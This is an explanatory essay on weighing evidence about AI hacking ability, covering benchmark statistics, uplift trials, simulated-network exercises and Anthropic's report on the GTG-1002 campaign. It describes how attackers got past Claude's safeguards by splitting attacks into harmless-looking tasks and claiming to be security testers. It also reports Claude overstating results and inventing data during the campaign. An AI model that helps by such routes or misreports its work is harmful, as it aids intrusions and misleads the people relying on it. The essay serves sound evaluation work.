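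A small token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions, while a week-long task would take billions. An agent that fails a long task on a small budget may have been able to finish it with more tokens. The most useful reports show the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a minimum estimate of the agent's skill.

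Many attackers can afford larger token budgets. Runs with a budget of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200. Cost per success is a better measure of the threat than the success rate, although it leaves out the risk that a failed attempt alerts the victim.

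The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a collection of published scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 39.4% with the OpenHands scaffold and 60.2% with SageAgent. The higher score came from the lower reasoning setting, so extra reasoning does not explain the difference. The runs may have differed in other ways, and scores collected from several teams are weaker evidence than one team's test of both scaffolds. Still, a GPT-5 score on CyberGym is incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

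Refusals and broken tasks lower scores too. AISI found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks but did them when asked again. An evaluator who stopped at the refusal would have measured the model's willingness instead of its skill. AISI also found that a configuration mistake had made one of its own tasks impossible, and counting that task would have lowered every model's score.

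### Current scores and saturation

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. It can still show that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but not how far the model exceeds that level or which of two strong models is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on a test called ExploitBench. A later model cannot beat that score, even if it is a much better hacker.

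Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved 83.1% of the tasks in CyberGym with one attempt each. Tech Jacks Solutions, which collected the published scores, warns against comparing this score with the results in the original CyberGym paper. Anthropic used all 1,507 tasks, while the paper's main results come from 300. If those 300 are harder or easier than the rest, part of any difference between the scores comes from the choice of tasks.

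Having one evaluator run every model on the same tasks avoids that problem. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) does this with private tasks in which agents find and repair security bugs. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. Since half the work is repair, the scores are only indirect evidence of skill at attacking.

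The order of those three may also be due to chance. If each model attempted each task once and all the results were independent, it would take about 2,200 tasks for a lead of 2.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models task by task would reduce that number, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Still, a lead of two or three points is rarely a good reason to call one model the better hacker.

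### What ten attempts can show

Long tasks are expensive to repeat, so evaluators often run them ten times or fewer. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and its true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still about 5% when p = 0.26. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 26%, so the result doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Thirty failures in a row would lower the bound to about 10%, and a hundred would lower it to about 3%.

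A modest success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a rate of 30%, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts are seldom independent, though, because the same defence may stop all ten, or the victim may notice the second and block the rest.

Readers should check how many attempts count towards a score. Pass@1 allows one attempt per task, while pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score about 30% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@5.

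Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the older one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these twenty attempts are weak evidence that it is.

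Adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones when estimating how a model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Five runs on each of the eight expert tasks in AISI's 70-task set make 40 attempts, but a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 40 attempts carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. AISI accounts for this by resampling both tasks and runs when it calculates the uncertainty in its time horizons.

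### Trials with and without AI

None of these tests measures uplift, how much better the same attacker does with AI than without it, because none includes a group of people working without AI. A randomised trial includes such a group and assigns people to it at random. The groups are therefore likely to be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

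A contest that compares teams with and without AI is not necessarily a randomized trial. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in which about 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Because the teams were not assigned at random, the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled or more committed, so the 27-point gap does not measure uplift from AI.

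*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on hacking that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three chains of tasks, each forming a complete attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so the trial did not rule out that AI made no difference.

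Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The trial therefore showed that those models did not enable these participants to carry out the harder attacks, but it could not detect help that took someone from a tenth of the way to half. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. Safeguards also had some effect, since half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

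By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer models had made its results out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using two of the company's 2026 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process hung. This is strong evidence that AI can now do what the trial's participants could not. The researchers' conclusion that novices could get the same results with the agent is plausible, but they ran it themselves and did not test novices.

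*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial of 40 people, matched in 20 pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. All the participants had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. Experts graded each security problem that a participant demonstrated from 1 to 8 points.

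Participants with AI scored 65.95 points on average, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The person with AI won in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.04% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24 to 76 points if the groups are treated as independent. AI also made people less careful about the rules. Fifteen of those using it attacked machines outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the others.

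Several differences from the RAND trial could explain the larger effect. Participants in the newer study used an agent that could carry out commands, and Yu and colleagues had chosen a model that seldom refused. They also gave credit for partial progress, so help could raise a participant's score even if it fell short of a complete attack. The two results are compatible, and the newer one is the better guide to what experienced people can do with current tools.

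Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a human. It scored 76 points, more than the average for people with AI, but did not get into the internal network. They take this to suggest that people and AI together can go further than either alone. But they ran the agent only once, and one failure is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI succeeded, which shows that the combination often works, but showing that the human was necessary would take many more runs of the agent.

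Both trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so neither shows how much a new model would add to what attackers can already download.

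## Judging red-team exercises and simulated networks

A model that does well on single hacking tasks may still fail at a whole attack, because an attack is a chain of steps and one failure can end it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each one independently with probability s, so that it completes the whole attack with probability s³². An agent with s = 0.95 would succeed 19% of the time, and one with s = 0.99 would succeed 72% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on separate tasks. Real agents can retry a step, so the formula underestimates their chances, but it shows how a small gain in reliability per step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

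Two OpenAI models performed similarly on single network-attack tasks but very differently on a simulated company network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success on the single tasks of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. When AISI had both models attack a simulated network called Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

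Red-team exercises can reveal such differences because the model has to plan, connect many steps and recover from mistakes on a realistic target. However, the results are statistically weaker and less open, because evaluators make few runs and usually keep the target private. The results also depend heavily on expert judgement about what a realistic network looks like, how long a person would need to break into it, and whether a model's method was new.

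### Six questions about an exercise

Many exercises start with the agent already inside the network, which penetration testers call assumed compromise. This is reasonable, because criminals often get in with stolen passwords and the evaluators may care most about what happens afterwards. But success in such an exercise is not evidence that the agent can gain initial access itself.

Evaluators sometimes plant a route to the goal, which is a sequence of weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. They then know that the target is solvable, and they can count how far each run gets. Without a planted route, as in a real network, success is more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no way to reach the goal.

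The result of an exercise can depend heavily on whether defenders were active. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders sharply reduced the attackers' success. Human defenders vary a great deal. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes exercises in which human attackers from CISA took over two real organisations. One organisation's security team isolated machines within minutes, while the other's never detected the break-in. An exercise "with defenders" could resemble either case, so a report on it should include who the defenders were, what they could see and how they could respond.

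An exercise tests stealth only if the agent is penalized for setting off alarms. Evaluators can do this even without defenders, for instance by ending a run after a set number of security alerts. Without a penalty, an agent can try every password on every machine, which could quickly expose a real intruder. Stealth may not improve along with other skills. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra, the newer model, did better both at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

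What a test shows depends partly on whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators who want to measure skill have good reason to remove the training and filters that make a model refuse. Their result then applies to people who can get around the safeguards or have permission to work without them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests to Astra therefore got through, but that isn't the success rate for a whole attack. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but also needs the model to keep producing useful answers for hours, while the company may be watching the account.

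The reliability of a result depends partly on who built the simulated network and who scored the runs. The builder decides how hard the exercise is, so it matters whether the builder gains from a high score or a low one. Scoring is most reliable when it depends on a fact that anyone with the logs could confirm, such as a recovered password, and less reliable when it depends on an expert's opinion that an attack "would have worked".

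### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours. The model had network access from the start, and the simulation contained a planted route, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. It had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access, and wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

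A later checkpoint of the model completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence of improvement over the earlier checkpoint's three of ten, because with so few attempts the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at roughly 11 to 60% for three successes and 31 to 83% for six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed three of ten, but that is too few attempts to show that it was as good as the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

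The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full solutions, because it distinguishes a run that failed near the end from one that barely started. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's three full solutions account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, which is still more than the average for all of Opus 4.6's runs. If the two models were equally good, the seven worst runs of one would normally average fewer steps than all the runs of the other.

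Evidence from a longer period also suggests improvement. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run by any of the seven models, at any budget, reached 22 steps, which Mythos Preview later matched on average. These results are good evidence that models improved from one generation to the next, but they don't show whether the later Mythos checkpoint was better than the earlier one. For that, comparing the two checkpoints' step counts would be more useful than comparing three solutions with six.

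However, some steps take more work than others. That best run covered 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but the researchers estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack, which makes the run 43% complete when measured by time. The figure for the same 32-step range in AISI's April announcement was 20 hours. A claim that a model did "20 hours of expert work" therefore depends on an estimate that could easily be off by a third.

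### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs machinery. The most recent models in the same study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office technology. Its failure is evidence about its ability to complete the whole attack, but not about its ability to attack the industrial part, which it never properly reached.

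The later checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the range, although its success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. It has now done better than the earlier checkpoint on two different ranges, which strengthens the case that it is more capable. But Cooling Tower, like The Last Ones, had a planted route and no defenders, so the result is poor evidence of whether the checkpoint could attack a working plant where people are watching the machinery.

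### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up, based on AISI's technical report. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company manages accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, which is split into three separate "forests" for corporate, management and research use. Control of one forest doesn't automatically give control of another. Other protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

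The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. They had a network connection but no login for the company's domains and, according to Thesis9, no internet access. AISI gave them only one goal, which was to recover the NT hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account of the research domain. An intruder who has this hash can often act as the administrator without learning the password.

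| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | No solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | No solution | $429 | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving out unfinished runs can inflate a model's success rate if the runs that break off are the ones going badly. The effect here is small, because counting the twelfth run as a failure would still leave a success rate of 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its independent runs, which puts the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%.

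The contrast between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is also far stronger evidence than the contrast between the two Mythos checkpoints. Even if AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol only three attempts, the chance that all three failures in 15 runs would fall to the older model is 1 in 455 if the models were equally good. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the result doesn't show that the task is beyond it.

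Both Astra models succeeded every time, so only time and cost can show which is better. The newer model took less than half the time and cost less than half as much. Some headlines used its best run instead of a typical one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opens with a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and gives the medians further down. The typical run took almost three times as long. Thesis9 also criticises reports that the model did in five hours what took people five months. AISI spent those months building the range, not breaking into it.

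AISI meant the models to start outside the network and work their way in. But a misconfigured router in the range let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside. They could then reach protected internal services, and the domain controllers that manage the accounts, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI therefore treats the exercise as one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has access to the network, although real routers contain mistakes too and exploiting one is a hacking skill. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

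Three conditions in the test network may each have made the models' task easier. No security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to alerts, so AISI draws no conclusion about whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused harm in a live network. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes stored login details harder to steal, because it worked badly on the range's nested virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

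The network also differed from a real company's in ways that could have made the attack harder or easier. It was small and had no cloud services, so a model had less to search through. But it also had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers can exploit in most organisations.

**Who ran the exercise.** AISI and the US security company SpecterOps built the range, so OpenAI did not build the test of its own models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security architecture. The recovered hash is either correct or wrong, so judging success required no expert opinion. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, which makes it unlikely that AISI made it easy on purpose.

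Expert opinion did play a part in AISI's statement that the models carried out "original and experimental security research". According to the technical report, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Outsiders would need the full logs to judge how original the work was. The claim of originality is weaker than the claim that the models reached the goal.

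Even with these limits, the result shows that two models, given only a goal, could reliably take control of a small, hardened Windows network by a route that nobody had planted. They needed an effective position inside the network and no one working to stop them. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do. Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift).

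### What counts as a hardened target

The result also bears on the thresholds that AI companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, with no human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems in actual use and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of the Astra models, and Thesis9 identifies the condition about end-to-end attacks as the relevant one. The models were given only a goal, and the target had serious protections. The evidence for "end-to-end" is weaker, because the router mistake let the models skip the break-in from outside.

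Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Both evaluations' findings can be true, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition.

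*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, acknowledges that several companies' thresholds refer to well-protected targets even though there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. One of Meta's thresholds is more specific. It covers the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example one that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. Zero Energy would not clearly qualify, since it was smaller than most company networks and behind on its updates. To judge a claim that a target was "hardened", a reader needs to know which protections were running.

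### How the NCSC used the result

The NCSC published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day as AISI's announcement. The text is more cautious than the title, warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC also said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards, but that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

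If a model can take over a network built to resist it, many ordinary networks with weaker protections should be vulnerable too. This inference is sound for the later stages of an attack on a network that nobody is monitoring. It is less certain for a large company with a security team, and the NCSC's hedged wording reflects that. The chance of detection is only partly reassuring, because one of the two organisations in the CISA exercises failed to detect a real intruder.

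The NCSC also predicted that open-weight models would probably reach comparable skill during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so that lag would put comparable open-weight models between March and May 2027. The prediction assumes that open-weight models are no further behind on long attacks than on the tests used to estimate the lag. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

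Because of this trend, the NCSC told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch the rest within hours and monitor them continuously. The advice is sensible, but Zero Energy supports only part of it. The models effectively started inside the network, so the exercise is weak evidence about attacks on internet-facing systems. Cases in which attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws, such as the PaperCut campaign, are better evidence for fast patching. The exercise is more relevant to the NCSC's advice to protect privileged accounts and practise responding to a break-in.

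### Findings that outsiders can check

Nobody outside AISI and its partners can rerun Zero Energy, so readers have to trust their account of it. Someone who finds a flaw in real software, however, can give others something to test. The most direct proof is a working exploit. Another researcher can install an unmodified copy of the software, run the exploit and check whether it gives the access the finder claimed. If it does, the flaw is real, whatever the finder's motives were.

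A patch from the software's maker is also good evidence that a bug is real, because a company rarely has a reason to invent faults in its own product. But it confirms less than an exploit does, since developers often fix a bug without checking whether an attacker could use it. A patch also seldom shows whether a model or a person found the bug. The best confirmation is an independent reproduction, in which a second team gets the same result from the published description, using its own tools.

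Finders often have to keep the details secret until users have installed a fix, so others may have nothing to check for months. In the meantime, a finder can publish the hash of a written report. When the full report comes out, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. Others still need to read the report to judge whether the finding is correct.

Repeated claims can easily be mistaken for independent confirmation, as Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview show. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* attributes to Anthropic the statement that the model can find zero-day vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits. It then states, without attribution, that Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A reader might take the second statement as the government agency's own finding. Unless the agency examined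 the vulnerabilities itself, its page adds no evidence to Anthropic's claims.

A total in the thousands can also combine suspected flaws that a model has flagged, flaws that a person has confirmed, and flaws that the software's maker has fixed. If a model flags 5,000 possible flaws and experts examine 200 of them and find that 180 are real, the model is right 90% of the time in that sample. That is impressive, but only 180 flaws are confirmed. How well that rate applies to the other 4,800 depends on whether the experts chose the 200 at random or picked the most promising ones.

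Patch counts are a partial check on the claim that AI finds software flaws in large quantities, and they don't depend on trusting an AI company. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of Linux had patched more than a thousand in one month. These numbers fit the claim, but they don't show how many of the flaws a model found. Experts had also not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, so the numbers are evidence that flaws are being found and fixed, not that attackers are using them.

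A smaller example is easier to interpret. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown mistake in its cloud environment that allowed attackers to impersonate other users. AISI was examining its own system, so this is not independent confirmation, but a security institute has little to gain from inventing such a mistake. Its engineers and security staff worked alongside the models, so the result shows that AI is useful to a skilled team, but not that it can do the job alone.

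Cryptography allows even stronger checks, since much of the evidence is mathematical. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. The paper describes an attack that Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

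Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, so halving it cuts the work needed to break the key by far more than half. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer and may be within reach of a well-funded attacker.

Outsiders can check such an attack without access to the model. They can follow the mathematical argument, or write their own program and run it against small keys. They can then test the prediction for full-sized keys by measuring how the effort grows with key size. A forged signature is even easier to check, because anyone with the public key can run the standard verification procedure on it.

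HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They knew HAWK better than almost anyone and had good reason to defend it, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was sound, much stronger than praise from Anthropic's partners or customers would have been.

The claim that the model found a serious weakness in a well-studied scheme is therefore about as well supported as any claim about AI and hacking. Related claims are less well supported. Only a full record of the 60 hours, not a check of the mathematics, could show how much the researcher contributed. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many other schemes the model attacked without result. No one broke into a system, because HAWK was not yet in use.

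## Judging a report of a real attack

Nobody can rerun a real attack to check a report about it, so readers depend on what the reporter could see. An AI company and a security firm could both report accurately on the same attack and still disagree about how much of it AI carried out, or whether it succeeded.

### What each reporter can see

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
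|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The attacker's prompts, the model's replies, the commands it issued and the output it received | Work with other tools or other companies' models, and most of what happened on the victim's side |
| The victim's network | How the intruder got in, what they reached and what they took | Which model, if any, chose the commands |
| An exposed attacker server | Tools, stolen files and some of the agent's logs | Deleted files, unsaved conversations and work on other machines |
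| Recovered code | What the code would do if it ran | Who or what wrote it, and whether it ever worked on a victim |

An AI provider's logs include the output of the agent's commands, so they may contain data from the victim's systems, such as a list of customer records. A copy of those records is good evidence that the agent reached the victim's database. The model's own statement that it reached the database is much weaker evidence, because models produce such statements even when they have failed. A case report that counts successful break-ins should therefore state which kind of evidence the count is based on.

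In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity had to infer this, and The Stack quotes its warning that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence". It still had high confidence, because it had seen nonsensical decisions, a fast pace and a wide variety of campaigns. People also make nonsensical decisions, and a large team can work fast, so the argument depends on finding all three signs together.

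### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts involved and published a report in November. It called the group behind the attacks GTG-1002 and linked it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group had built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked harmless by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

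A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, mostly with common open-source tools. People decided whether to launch an exploit, whether to use stolen passwords to move further into the network, and which data to take. Claude worked largely without instructions between those decisions, including when it sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

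Most of the attacks failed. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17%. Two news articles got this wrong in opposite directions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that, according to Anthropic, the group breached at least 30 organisations. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* says Anthropic reported that the attack was ultimately prevented.

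Anthropic did not explain how it confirmed the intrusions, which matters because Claude's output was unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic's admission of these errors is credible because it makes the company's product look less capable. Murray (2025) suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these errors may also help explain the failures.

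### What the 80 to 90% measures

The most widely quoted finding is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. Its full report refers to "tactical operations", while its web summary refers to "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says it is unclear whether the two phrases mean the same thing. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, applied the figure to work that previously required humans when he gave sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). "Tactical operations" is the narrowest of these descriptions because it leaves out choosing targets and planning.

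Anthropic says it estimated the share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish a count of tasks, so nobody else can recalculate the figure. But the full report includes two examples with times, which allow a rough check.

| Example | Claude's work | Human work | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8 to 14% |
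| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4 to 14% |

The lowest share in the first row assumes two minutes of human work and four hours of Claude's, and the highest assumes ten minutes of human work and one hour of Claude's. If longer runs also needed longer reviews, the human share in both examples was about 3 to 5%. Anthropic put the human share of "total effort" at 10 to 20%, which is higher than most of these values. Its estimate probably includes human work that the examples leave out, or measures effort by something other than time.

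Time is a poor measure of who was in control. In the first example a person approved the exploit, and in the second a person approved the final choice of data to steal. People made every decision at these approval gates, even though they worked only a tiny share of the hours. Claude did not decide alone to break in, but it did make many smaller choices, such as which password to try on which system.

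Anthropic's web summary puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. If "campaign" means the attack on one target, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions had all 30 attacks reached every decision point. If it means the whole operation, they made about five. The first reading fits the examples better, since people reviewed results for individual targets.

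The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. Anthropic published no total for the hours worked, so the numbers here are invented to show the effect. If Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets and people spent half an hour reviewing each one, the human share would be 15 of 315 hours, or about 5%. If people had also spent 200 hours building the framework, their share would be 215 of 515 hours, or about 42%. Attackers can reuse a framework, so the time spent building it becomes a smaller share of the total with each new target.

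The short review times are also hard to reconcile with Claude's unreliability. Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all the claimed results carefully, which is difficult to do in two to ten minutes after a run covering hundreds of services. Either the examples leave out some of the checking, or the attackers checked less than they needed to.

Graham also gave Congress a "preliminary estimate" that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. This is a claim about uplift, but Anthropic had no comparison with the same attackers working without AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that it remained unclear which tasks AI had actually sped up and which ones standard tools could have done.

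The evidence best supports the limited claim that Claude carried out most of the steps after people had built the framework and chosen a target, and that people approved the few steps that mattered most. This was still a serious development in 2025, but "AI did 90% of a cyberattack" describes it poorly.

### The corrected speed

Anthropic's web summary originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November 2025, a day after publication, the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means no more than ten, the original figure was at least 200 times too high. Anthropic dated and explained the correction, but the error survived elsewhere, including in an article from LexisNexis (2025). A reader who finds a striking number in a news story should check it against the current version of the original source.

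Anthropic argued in its full report that the pace of the operation "proves" the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person to type each one. But Graham testified that the attackers used many accounts with separate copies of Claude. Thirty copies that each made one request every ten seconds, for example, would together make three per second. A simple script could also send prepared requests at that rate. The pace is good evidence of automation, but you would need the content of the logs to tell whether Claude or a script chose the next step.

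### The dispute over missing indicators

Critics objected most that the report contained nothing outsiders could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that defenders already had ways to detect the techniques it described. A security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack, said the report also lacked other details that threat reports normally contain, such as the names of the attackers' tools and the matching ATT&CK techniques.

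Murray contrasts the report with an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage that CISA and agencies in other countries had published with detailed indicators.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioning why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. He seems to have misread Anthropic's figure, which was Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it fulfilled. Anthropic described how the attackers avoided refusals but did not publish how often Claude refused or failed, so Tentler's question about reliability remains open.

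Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The security professional Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it had an interest too. Motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but readers can't tell from them whether the attack happened.

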